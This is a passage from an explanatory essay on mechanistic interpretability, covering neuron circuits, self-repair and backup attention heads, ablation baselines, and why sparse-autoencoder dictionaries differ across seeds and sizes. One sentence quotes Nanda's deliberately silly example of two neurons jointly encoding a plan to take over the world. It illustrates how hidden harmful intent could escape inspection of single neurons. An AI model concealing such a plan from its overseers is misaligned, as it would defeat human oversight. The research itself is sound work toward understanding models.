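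The earlier work used the coordinates of an MLP's output, which is the sum of what all its neurons add. Those coordinates belong to the residual stream, where the axes are largely arbitrary. Arora and colleagues used the activations of the neurons themselves, and their circuits for the subject–verb agreement task were about 100 times smaller. This result is some of the best evidence that neurons are special. Random directions can look meaningful too, as they did in BERT, so a claim about neurons needs a comparison with units that aren't special. Tigges and colleagues use random directions as a baseline for the same reason.

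The remaining gap came from the method of choosing neurons. The usual method moves each neuron's activation in small steps from its value on a contrasting sentence to its value on the real one, and adds up the estimated effects on the answer. This is slow, and in deep models the estimates are noisy. Arora and colleagues used a method called RelP, which holds the model's nonlinear operations constant, much as Golden did, and needs one backward pass through the model instead of ten. They chose neurons on 300 pairs of sentences and tested the circuit on 40 new pairs.

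A circuit of about 100 neurons was enough to control whether the model chose the singular or the plural verb. A circuit of about 200 scored nearly perfectly on both faithfulness and completeness, which measures whether the behaviour disappears when the researchers ablate only the circuit. Sparse-autoencoder circuits were no smaller. In a second task, the model had to name the capital of a given city's state. Small sets of neurons represented the intermediate step from the city to its state, and the researchers could change the model's answer by changing those neurons' activations.

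Neurons also have a practical advantage. They are the model's own parts, so a description in terms of neurons starts without the reconstruction error that a sparse autoencoder introduces and that nobody can interpret.

Even a small circuit can consist of parts that people find hard to read, and human judges have rated dictionary entries as more readable than neurons. The low scores for neurons in *Towards Monosemanticity* were a large part of the original case for sparse autoencoders. But the longest dictionary had 256 times as many entries as the model had neurons, so each entry could cover a much narrower subject, which is easier to label. Current models have hundreds of thousands of neurons or more, and Cammarata finds that larger models have narrower neurons. The old scores are therefore weak evidence of how a modern model's neurons would compare with a dictionary of similar length.

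### Readable neurons in very large numbers

The companion paper's sparsity figures come from a single model, in a test that fixed how many neurons to keep. inneratom-ai adapted the test and ran it on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The study fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model needed on each token to stay within that limit.

In all four families of dense models (those without separate experts), larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons in total, so the number it needed went up about twentyfold:

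| Family | Parameters, smallest to largest | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

These numbers are consistent with the circuits of 100 or 200 neurons, because such a circuit accounts only for the difference between two verb forms. The largest Gemma needs 286,000 neurons to make nearly its usual prediction about every possible next token. Even for a prompt of six tokens, a diagram with a separate box for each neuron at each token would need about 1.7 million boxes.

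The study also found that mixture-of-experts models can make neurons look more selective than they are. A neuron inside an expert receives only the tokens that the router sends to that expert. If those tokens are alike, the neuron's strongest activations will fall on a narrow set of tokens even if the neuron isn't very selective. In two such models, inneratom-ai sorted the tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective as they had with the router. The same may not hold for the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

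Cammarata expects a network's size to help researchers understand it. In passages of the essay that thezvi quotes, Cammarata compares the work to a jigsaw or a crossword, in which each piece limits what its neighbours can be. Understanding a whole network might therefore be easier than understanding only the parts that matter most for safety. AI agents could do much of the labelling. In the most ambitious version of this idea, the approach might be most of what interpretability needs, but Cammarata marks that as highly speculative.

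Neurons are fixed parts of a model, and finding them doesn't require training a second network. Their meanings are also largely fixed, though more so for what a neuron adds than for what activates it, and more so for strong activations than for weak ones. Most researchers in 2023 believed these meanings were much less fixed. Still, a lot can remain unexplained in a large network. A model with a million neurons has two million poles, so if 2 to 4% of them remain unexplained, that is 40,000 to 80,000 poles.

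Even complete labels might not reveal what neurons do in combination. In Hindustan Times, Nanda gives the deliberately silly example of a neuron for pointed objects that could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. The 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL form about 47 billion pairs, and a single neuron's label gives no information about most of them. To rule out a dangerous combination, a researcher would need to know how later neurons respond to many neurons at once, and that information is in the connections.

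Fact recall is a more ordinary example of the same difficulty. Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong. Most of the neurons involved represented concepts related to the fact, so a person could interpret each neuron's contribution, but the contributions reached the answer by several paths. Switching off one neuron may therefore leave the answer unchanged even though that neuron helped produce it.

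## Computation that is spread out and duplicated

Shone and Dunlap found that changing one neuron rarely made a model forget a fact. This could have any of three causes, and each would need a different diagram. The computation may be distributed, with many parts each contributing a little. It may be redundant, with several parts that could each do the whole job. Or the model may compensate, meaning that a part changes its behaviour once another part is gone.

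### Two parts that could each do the job

Suppose a network's output depends on two parts with activations $a = 1$ and $b = 1$:

$$y = \min(1,\ a + b)$$

Suppose two parts of a model, $a$ and $b$, can each produce an output of 1 on their own. If we set only one of them to 0, the output stays at 1, but if we set both to 0, it falls to 0. A researcher who ablated the parts one at a time and drew only those that made a difference would leave out both, so the diagram would not show what produces the output.

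A Shapley division, a method from game theory, avoids this mistake. It adds the parts in every possible order and gives each part its average contribution. If $a$ comes first, it raises the output from 0 to 1 and $b$ adds nothing. In the other order, $b$ gets all the credit, so each part receives 0.5 on average. But two parts that each supply half of the output would also receive 0.5, so the credits alone don't reveal how the parts work together. Removing the parts separately and jointly reveals more:

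| Type | Rule | Output intact | Without $a$ | Without $b$ | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed | $y = (a+b)/2$, with $a = b = 1$ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Redundant | $y = \min(1, a+b)$, with $a = b = 1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Compensating | $y = a+b$, with $a = 1$ and $b = 1-a$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The redundant and compensating networks give the same outputs in every test. To tell them apart, a researcher has to look at $b$, which is active all along in the redundant network but becomes active in the compensating one only when $a$ is removed.

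Distributed computation can look like redundancy if researchers check only whether the model's answer changes. If eight heads each add 0.5 to an answer's margin of 4 over the alternative, removing one leaves a margin of 3.5 and the same answer. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) describes such a case in Qwen-VL 7B, a model that answers questions about images, where 21 heads favour the answer that fits the model's prior knowledge when the image contradicts that knowledge. Of the answers that changed when the researchers ablated the whole group, 85.5% stayed the same whichever single head they ablated. Single ablations still lowered the margin by 0.2 to 1.7, so the individual heads were contributing. In another model, PaliGemma 3B, the share was only 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect.

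### Heads that take over

A well-known case of duplication comes from GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 144 attention heads. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how it completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three heads, which they called name movers, attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. When the team disabled all three, the margin of "Mary" over "John" fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. The team called the eight most influential of these backup name movers.

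Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured this response in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Removing the name movers raised the backups' direct contribution to the margin from 0.57 to 1.68, so the backups compensated for the loss. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

Only some of the backups resembled the name movers before the knockout. Wang and colleagues found that four behaved much like them, two copied both names equally, and two favoured "John". Biologists call this kind of backup degeneracy, which Edelman and Gally (2001), in *Degeneracy and complexity in biological systems*, define as the ability of structurally different elements to perform the same function. They consider it ubiquitous in biology. *Network, degeneracy and bow tie*, an article on the immune system, uses boats to distinguish degeneracy from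 redundancy, with twin engines as redundant parts and sails and oars as degenerate ones. *Degeneracy*, another article on biological systems, stresses that the functions of degenerate parts overlap only partially.

Partial overlap would explain why training keeps the backup heads. Wang and colleagues thought training was unlikely to favour perfectly redundant parts, but heads with different jobs can easily overlap on one kind of sentence. Rushing and Nanda's *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports that the backup heads sometimes move names in more general text. A picture of only how the intact model handles the Mary-and-John sentences might omit the backups, but a picture meant for every input would need to include them.

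### The Hydra effect and self-repair

Wang and colleagues suspected that the model had learned to compensate for missing heads because it was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a model during training. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, which ruled dropout out as a general explanation. They gave the model 1,209 prompts that called for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured how much each layer's output directly raised the score of the model's top answer. They then replaced that output with the same layer's output on other prompts to see whether later layers compensated.

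"The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations" gives examples in which a later attention layer contributed more after an earlier one was removed. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the preferred answer, also lowered it less. When the removed layer was in the middle of the model, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. The compensation was most predictable for layer 23 of 32, where a linear fit on the layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance in later compensation.

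The MLP layers' response can look like repair even when no other part does what the removed part did. Rushing and Nanda give the example of a component that adds $x$ to a token's score and a later one that responds by subtracting $0.7x$. Together they add $0.3x$. If we remove the first, the second stops subtracting, so the score falls by only $0.3x$. Two attention heads in GPT-2 small behave like this when they lower the scores of names that earlier heads have copied. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in the Mary-and-John task to them.

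Normalisation can also hide damage from removing a head. Suppose the stream has size 10 and its alignment with the correct token's direction is 20. Dividing the alignment by the size gives a score of 2. Removing a head that supplied 2 of those 20 should lower the score by 0.2. But if removing it also shrinks the stream to 9.5, the score is $18/9.5 \approx 1.89$, and almost half of the expected drop disappears. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this mechanism offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat the number as a rough guide.

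The main experiment used a million tokens of training data for Pythia-1B and replaced the outputs of single heads with outputs from unrelated text. Similar tests were run on other models. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and very uneven. For the same head, self-repair could be absent on one token and so strong on another that the model did better without the head.

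Rushing and Nanda argue that researchers can still largely rely on ablation to find circuits despite this problem, because a few parts matter far more than the rest. An ablation that underestimates an important part's effect by half will usually still identify it. This argument is convincing for ordinary text, where repair is incomplete, but not for cases like the name movers, where repair hid almost the whole effect. Rushing and Nanda also accept that researchers may wrongly include or exclude borderline parts.

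### Repair in larger models

It is less clear whether compensation matters as much in larger models. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues compared six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters on the Mary-and-John task in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (November 2026). They ablated heads that retrieve the correct name until those heads' direct contribution to the margin had fallen by 0.5. In the smallest model, the rest of the network restored about 0.55, so the margin ended up slightly above normal. In the largest, the margin still fell by about 0.38.

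Much of the difference comes from heads that normally lower the correct name's score. They reduce the margin by about 1.1 in the smallest model and 0.2 in the largest, so the margin recovers less in the largest model when their effect weakens. But the largest model still has backups. In a related test with more damage, Gupta and colleagues held its responding heads at their normal outputs, and the loss grew by another 0.30. Covering 90% of the positive response took 34 heads, compared with one in the 1-billion-parameter model. If that pattern holds elsewhere, backup circuits in large models will be harder to draw even though they repair less. However, the Pythia models date from 2023, and these experiments cover only one type of sentence.

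Some compensation may be a by-product of how layers interact in an intact model. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, many layers partly reverse what the previous layer wrote. The average cosine similarity between the contributions of neighbouring layers was around −0.2, where 0 means unrelated and −1 means exactly opposite. Doubling a layer's contribution made the next layer oppose it more strongly. Removing the contribution sometimes led the next layer to add something in the same direction, an effect that was strongest in early layers.

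A layer that always adjusts to its input would appear to repair damage, although Patrawala and colleagues caution that the response to removal may have a separate cause. GPT-2 models don't show this reversal between neighbouring layers, so it can't explain the backup name movers.

### How many neurons a riddle needs

In Goodfire's essay on readable neurons, Qwen3-32B answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", but without a group of 18 neurons it answered "Simba". Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked how many neurons are needed to change an answer this way and whether other neurons would work too. Yavuz tested three smaller models from different families (Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B) on two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*.

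For each two-step question, Yavuz selected twelve neurons and set them to the activations they had when the model answered only the first step, such as "Simba". In 28 of 32 cases, the model then ranked this intermediate answer above the correct one. Twelve randomly chosen neurons never had this effect. The selected neurons also had much less effect on other two-step questions than on the question they were selected for.

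Twelve neurons have $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ subsets, few enough to test them all. The smallest subset that changed the model's preferred answer had between one and eight neurons, depending on the question and model. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common each changed the answer. This happened in 3 of 10 cases for Qwen, 7 of 10 for Llama and 7 of 8 for Gemma.

Such alternatives were more common when the model was less confident. They existed in 13 of 15 cases with an original margin below 4, but in only 4 of 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the results, so the exact contrast deserves little weight, but we would expect the pattern from simple arithmetic. Suppose each of twelve neurons can reduce the margin by 1. If the margin is 3.5, any four neurons are enough, so the twelve can be split into three separate groups that each work. If the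 margin is 7.5, eight neurons are needed, and any two groups of eight must share at least four.

Separate groups that each change the answer are therefore weak evidence of redundancy in the sense of $\min(1, a+b)$. Distributed contributions can also produce such groups, and Yavuz's results look mostly distributed. A scaled sum of the single-neuron effects predicted the subsets' effects well, with a median $R^2$ between 0.84 and 0.90. The subsets had about a fifth less effect than the plain sum, which suggests some overlap. Only 22 of 2,112 pairs of neurons interacted clearly, although measurement noise could have hidden weaker interactions. So listing the twelve individual effects would describe such a group much more compactly than listing every subset that changes the answer.

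The study can't establish how common backups are, because Yavuz chose neurons that mattered individually, and a dormant backup rarely would. Yavuz also identified the separate subsets by their effect on the margin and did not check them by having the models write out their answers.

### Zero is not a neutral value

Ablation replaces a component's activation with another value, and the choice of value can reverse the conclusion. In a separate experiment, Yavuz gave Qwen3-0.6B ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers. Setting twelve selected neurons to zero lowered the correct answer's margin by 27%, while zeroing random neurons made almost no difference. The effect held for reworded questions and for ten new ones. By the usual standards, these results would place the neurons in a circuit for recalling capitals, but the margin barely changed when Yavuz instead gave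 them the activations they had on other capital questions.

The neurons' activations were nearly the same on every question, with a typical magnitude of 2.53 and a typical difference from their average of 0.12. If a neuron always has an activation of 2.5, zeroing it removes a signal that later layers may depend on, while replacing it with its value from another question changes nothing. A diagram could include such a neuron as a constant, but labeling it "Paris" would be wrong because its activation carries no information about the question.

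The two methods sometimes agree. For the neurons that Yavuz selected by zeroing on the two-step questions, replacing their values with values from another question did about as much damage as setting them to zero.

Zeroing can also distort the stream's size. In the last attention layer of Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda found that zeroing one head could raise the correct token's score even when the head had been supporting that token. Only normalisation could have caused this, because no later part of the model could respond. Wang and colleagues found zeroing noisy and instead used averages over sentences with three unrelated names. These averages kept the grammatical information but removed the information about which name was repeated. Each line in their diagram therefore depends on a comparison with that set of sentences.

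### Drawing alternative paths

Redundancy can be drawn in a diagram. In the $\min(1, a+b)$ example, two lines can meet at a junction marked "either is enough". For compensation, the diagram also needs a line from $a$ to $b$ to show that $b$ stays inactive while $a$ works. These rules are fixed, even though the active path changes. Wang and colleagues included the backup heads in their 26-head circuit. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) uses three kinds of junction: AND for inputs that must act together, OR for alternatives, and ADDER for contributions that add up. In the Mary-and-John task, OR junctions typically joined parts in nearby layers, while ADDER junctions spanned the longest distances.

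To find an OR junction, researchers can start with everything removed and restore one part at a time. In the $\min(1, a+b)$ example, restoring either part brings the output back to 1. This test fails for an AND junction such as $y = ab$, where restoring one part has no effect, although removing one from the intact circuit brings the output to 0. Gong and colleagues note that *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* combines both kinds of test. Real circuits mix the two junctions, so restoring a backup may have no effect until researchers also restore its inputs.

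Testing combinations directly soon becomes impractical. If any one of ten parts is enough, removing nine changes nothing, so tests of pairs or triples would miss all ten. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. The three name movers and eight backups are one of about $9 \times 10^{15}$ possible groups of eleven. Even the 26 heads in the published circuit have 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues couldn't test them all, so they searched for subsets whose removal would affect the circuit and the whole model differently. Removing some of the subsets they found made the two differ by as much as 87% of the original margin, so the diagram was still incomplete even though it included the backups.

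Gong and colleagues narrow the search by starting from a known circuit. They measure the effect of ablating each remaining head twice, once with the name movers present and once without them, and rank the heads by how much that effect grows. This takes 284 measurements for 141 heads. They prove that measuring parts individually in the intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from a part that does nothing, so some comparison of this kind is necessary.

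The method ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Adding the eight highest-ranked heads to a circuit without backups cut its error in predicting how the full model responds to losing the name movers from 0.47 to 0.24. Across several mechanisms, however, the ranking correlated only weakly with how much each head repaired, at 0.12 on average. Researchers must also decide what to remove first, and finding a backup's own backups would take another round.

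Some circuits seem to have no compact substitute. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) identified circuits for animacy, the distinction between living and non-living things, in four models. After removing each circuit's connections, the researchers repeated their search on what remained and recovered almost none of the behaviour. They acknowledge that the search could have missed a backup spread over a much larger set of connections.

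## Why one network yields several lists of features

Before researchers can remove or restore parts of a network, they need a list of parts. Heads and neurons come with the architecture, but researchers have to find the features, usually by training a sparse autoencoder to learn a list of directions, called a dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether this method could produce a definitive, or "canonical", list. Such a list would be unique (no different list does equally well), complete (nothing is left out) and atomic (no item breaks down into simpler ones).

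### Red squares

Leask and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Suppose that every input shows one coloured shape, and that each colour and each shape has its own direction of length 1, perpendicular to all the others. The activation for a red square is then

$$x = r + s$$

where $r$ is the direction for red and $s$ the direction for square. A dictionary with six entries, one for each colour and each shape, rebuilds this activation from two entries with strength 1, for a total strength of 2. A dictionary with nine entries, one for each combination, has a single entry for red squares, $q = (r+s)/\sqrt{2}$. It rebuilds the same activation as $\sqrt{2}\,q$, with a total strength of about 1.41.

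Both dictionaries reconstruct every input exactly, so reconstruction error can't be used to choose between them. The usual sparsity penalty on total strength is lower for the nine combinations. They also fit a tighter limit on the number of active entries, since each input needs one entry instead of two. But someone who also wanted a short list might prefer separate colours and shapes. With ten of each, that list would have 20 entries instead of the 100 needed for combinations.

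Converting between the lists is easy in this example because "red square" is a scaled sum of "red" and "square". The lists still differ in what happens when a researcher switches off one entry. Removing "red" leaves an uncoloured square, but removing any single entry from the list of combinations does not have that effect.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

Leask and colleagues trained eight autoencoders on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 entries. They also used two existing dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 entries. In a procedure called stitching, they added an entry from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. If the error fell, the entry supplied information the smaller dictionary lacked. If it rose, the smaller dictionary already covered that information, and the combined dictionary counted it twice.

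Many entries in the larger dictionaries lowered the error. Of the 1,536 entries in the second-smallest GPT-2 dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. One responded to the phrase "make sure". When it was active, the smallest dictionary's error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, twice the increase in the larger dictionary, which had the entry. Small dictionaries are therefore incomplete, and the largest may be too, since the last doubling in size still lowered the error from 1.21 to 1.14. Some of the remaining error, however, could come from imprecise strengths instead of missing entries.

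Other entries in the larger dictionaries represented the same information as entries in the smaller one, but in more detail. *Towards Monosemanticity* had already described this effect, called feature splitting. In its example, a single entry for base64, a way of writing data as text, became three entries in a larger dictionary: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ordinary text. Leask and colleagues also found combinations, where an entry in a larger dictionary closely resembled several entries in the smaller one, just as "red square" resembles both "red" and "square".

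If large dictionaries contain combinations, it should be possible to split those combinations into parts. Leask and colleagues tried this with a meta-autoencoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on the directions in another dictionary instead of on the model's activations. It represented each of the 49,152 directions in a GPT-2 dictionary with about four items from a list of 2,304. It split an entry for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of an entry's parts, a language model picked the right entry from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

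The parts also resembled the entries of a 3,072-entry dictionary trained directly on GPT-2. This is good evidence that many entries in large dictionaries aren't atomic, but weaker evidence that the parts are. The meta-autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so "Einstein" may include something specific to Einstein that none of the parts contains. It also had a fixed size and a limit on active entries, so its list depends on the same kinds of choices as the list it decomposed.

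### The same size, a different seed

The random seed used in training can change the list, as can the autoencoder's size. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders of the same size on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. They matched the entries of two dictionaries one to one to make the pairs as similar as possible. They counted an entry as shared if the direction it reads from and the direction it writes to were both matched to the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

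Paulo and Belrose found that two dictionaries for an MLP in Llama 3 8B, each with 131,000 entries, shared only 30% of them. Two dictionaries for Pythia 160M, each with about 33,000 entries, shared 42%. Training more dictionaries raised the share of entries with a match only slowly. When they compared nine, about 35% of the entries in a typical dictionary still appeared in none of the other eight.

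Some of the unshared entries were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. The entry paired with it in the other dictionary responded to short strings of characters inside longer words. A researcher using only the second dictionary would have had no reason to suspect that the first entry existed.

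How much the lists overlap depends on the method. In Paulo and Belrose's tests, larger dictionaries and more active entries reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. The overlap was higher for autoencoders with the ordinary sparsity penalty than for TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of the strongest entries and set the rest to zero.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured this effect more closely with 96 TopK autoencoders trained on one layer of GPT-2. For each entry, they counted how many other runs contained a similar direction. They then repeated the test with other types of autoencoder, all with 16,384 entries, including JumpReLU, which learns a separate activation threshold for each entry:

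| Type | Active entries per token | Variance explained | Entries found in at least 95% of runs | Entries found in at most 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

Agreement is much higher than in Llama, but the dictionaries are also much smaller, and entries only had to match in the direction they write to. More training doesn't seem to remove the disagreement. After training on 10 billion tokens, about 8% of the TopK entries still appeared in almost no other run.

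Switching off unstable entries harmed the model's predictions much less than switching off stable ones, even though Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four times as many unstable entries to allow for how rarely they were active. The unstable entries also responded more often to fragments of words or to punctuation. A list of a model's main features might therefore be more consistent across seeds than the 30% figure suggests, although rare features could be what someone checking for unusual behaviour needs to find.

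Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable directions from one run, taken together, covered much the same region of activation space as those from another. They suggest that the runs often yield different axes within a shared region. In an artificial dataset, they placed 80 features in general positions and 20 in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the 80 reliably, but their entries for the 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of other runs.

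The artificial case shows that this can happen. The evidence from GPT-2 is less decisive because, by the team's measure, the unstable directions fill about 60% of the available dimensions, and even two unrelated regions of that size would overlap a good deal.

### Straight lines or curves

Features that share a plane are natural if some properties lie on curves instead of straight lines. Suppose a model represents the time of day as a position on a circle. Four arrows, pointing right, up, left and down, can rebuild any position using at most two arrows at once. Turn all four by 45 degrees and they work just as well:

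| Position on the circle | Strengths with the original arrows | Strengths with the turned arrows |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 and 0 | 0.71 and 0.71 |
| 30° | 0.87 and 0.50 | 0.97 and 0.26 |
| 45° | 0.71 and 0.71 | 1 and 0 |

If all times of day are equally common, the average total strength is about 1.27 for both sets, so the sparsity penalty doesn't favor either one. Two seeds could easily produce different sets, and neither would be wrong. Gerasimov and colleagues cite Bhalla, Fel and others, who argued in 2026 that disagreement between seeds should be expected for features with several dimensions.

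Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found a curve of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model. To predict where lines will break in a text of limited width, the model keeps track of how many characters the current line already contains. A learned dictionary had ten entries for this count. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, and for most counts two entries were active at once.

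Gurnee and colleagues then averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variation. They could therefore describe the same representation as ten features that switch on and off or as one quantity that moves along a curve. The sum of the ten features closely approximated the curve, with slight kinks near the features.

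Experiments confirmed that the model uses this representation. Moving an activation to the position for a different count changed where the model broke the line. Removing the whole six-dimensional region had a large effect only when the next token was a line break.

The curve makes one step of the computation much easier to describe. Some attention heads rotate the curve for the current count so that it lines up with the curve for the line's maximum width, and the match is strongest when a certain number of characters remain. Describing the same step with separate features requires many connections between two families of features. Gurnee and colleagues call this complication a tax on the interpretation. But they could draw the curve only because they already knew which quantity to look for. A dictionary can give researchers the first hint of an unknown quantity, and nobody has a comparable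 general method for finding curves.

### Taking the weights apart instead

All these lists describe activations. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) gives the case for decomposing the weights instead: if training writes a network's mechanisms into its weights, that is a natural place to look for them. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) splits each weight matrix into a sum of very simple ones:

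$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

Each piece measures how far an activation points along one direction, $v_c$, and adds that multiple of another direction, $u_c$. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) later extended the approach to a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. About 10,000 pieces ended up in use, and the model needed 205 of them on average for each token.

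The pieces have to add up to the original weights, each has to be simple, and the network should need as few of them as possible to process each input. The strictest condition is that researchers must be able to switch off the pieces an input doesn't require, in any combination, fully or partly, without changing the output. During training, the method searches for the combinations that change the output most and adjusts the pieces to reduce that change.

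This condition rules out the list of coloured shapes that the sparsity penalty favoured. Suppose one piece of a weight matrix handles red squares and another handles red circles. A red square activates the first with strength 1.41, but it also activates the second with strength 0.71, because both shapes are red. An autoencoder can suppress the weaker response with a threshold, but a piece of a weight matrix has no threshold, so the red-circle piece would add some circle to the red square and make the output wrong.

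Bushnaq and colleagues tested whether their method avoids feature splitting by raising the maximum number of pieces eightfold. The number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (by a stricter count than the one that gave 10,000). They compared this with transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but predict an MLP's output from its input. There, the number of entries in use grew almost in proportion to the size of the dictionary.

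The pieces still depended on the seed. When Bushnaq and colleagues matched each piece with the most similar one from another run, the average cosine similarity was about 0.5 for the reading and writing directions separately and 0.28 for whole pieces. Single-layer transcoders, trained in the usual way, scored 0.81 on their writing directions. The team suspects that a network may have a range of equally good decompositions, and considers agreement between seeds less important than faithfulness.

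Faithfulness is not yet established either. A short search for damaging combinations of pieces did fairly little harm to the output, but a search eight times as long made it almost unrecognisable. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such searches might not be desirable, so it is unclear how much this failure should count against the method. The work also covers only a very small language model. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) reduces the effort required by looking only for the pieces that process a chosen set of texts, so it does not produce a complete list.

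### Making dictionaries agree

Some of the disagreement between seeds arises because an ordinary autoencoder calculates all its feature strengths in one step, and these are often not the best strengths for the dictionary it has learned. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, replaced that step with a separate search for each activation's best strengths. On artificial data with known features, this recovered the true dictionary almost perfectly in all 16 settings they tried, including several where ordinary autoencoders failed.

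Matched entries from different seeds had an average cosine similarity of 0.84 on activations from two small language models and two image models. That was 17.6% better than the average of six existing methods, but only 1.9% better than the best of them. The strengths of matched entries improved more, by 13.3% over the best existing method. Choi and colleagues haven't tested whether the gains hold for models with billions of parameters.

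Other proposals restrict what an autoencoder can learn. *Aligned Training* (2026) ties each entry's read direction to its write direction, and *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) makes the entries follow a set order.

Agreement between lists can be misleading if researchers pursue it alone. In one of Choi and colleagues' tests on an image model, leaving out a penalty on very similar entries raised the agreement score from 0.78 to 0.85, but 5,564 of the 12,288 entries were then near-duplicates. Agreement can also come from a shared starting point. Paulo and Belrose learned from DeepMind that all the autoencoders in its Gemma Scope collection began from the same seed, which may help explain why another team had found matching entries in neighbouring layers.

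Choi and colleagues' dictionaries also continued to change with size, even when they agreed across seeds. One entry for golden retrievers in a small dictionary corresponded to six entries in a dictionary four times as large, including ones for fur, tails, muzzles and puppies.

Differences between feature dictionaries of different sizes need not be a defect. Leask and colleagues suggest treating the sizes as levels of detail and choosing one to suit the task. This works well for an entry such as "golden retriever", which narrows a single broader entry. It works less well for an entry such as "Einstein", which combines several broader entries, because the levels then don't form a simple tree. It also can't explain why two dictionaries of the same size contain different features.

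### When a dictionary is provably unique

Mathematicians have studied for decades when sparse sums have only one solution. A standard condition uses the dictionary's spark, the smallest number of entries that are linearly dependent, meaning that some weighted sum of them cancels to zero. If each activation uses at most $m$ entries, its description is unique whenever

$$\text{spark}(D) > 2m$$

If two different sums of at most $m$ entries gave the same activation, subtracting one from the other would give a combination of at most $2m$ entries that equals zero. The condition rules out any such combination.

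Both dictionaries of coloured shapes pass this test. The six colours and shapes are perpendicular, so none of their combinations cancel. Among the nine combined entries, the smallest set that cancels has four members:

$$\text{red square} - \text{red circle} + \text{blue circle} - \text{blue square} = 0$$

The spark is therefore 4, which meets the condition, since each input uses only one entry and the spark only has to be greater than 2. So the strengths are unique for a given dictionary, but the condition doesn't determine which dictionary to use.

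The data must vary enough for that. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, describe results in which a dictionary is unique, apart from the order and scale of its entries, if it satisfies a condition like the one on spark and the strengths are diverse enough. The strengths in the coloured-shapes example are not diverse enough, because colour and shape always have the same strength. Suppose some inputs had the activation $2r + s$, with red twice as strong as square. The list of six could still rebuild it exactly, but no sum of the combined entries could, because each contains equal amounts of colour and shape. More varied data can therefore settle some disagreements that the original data leaves open.

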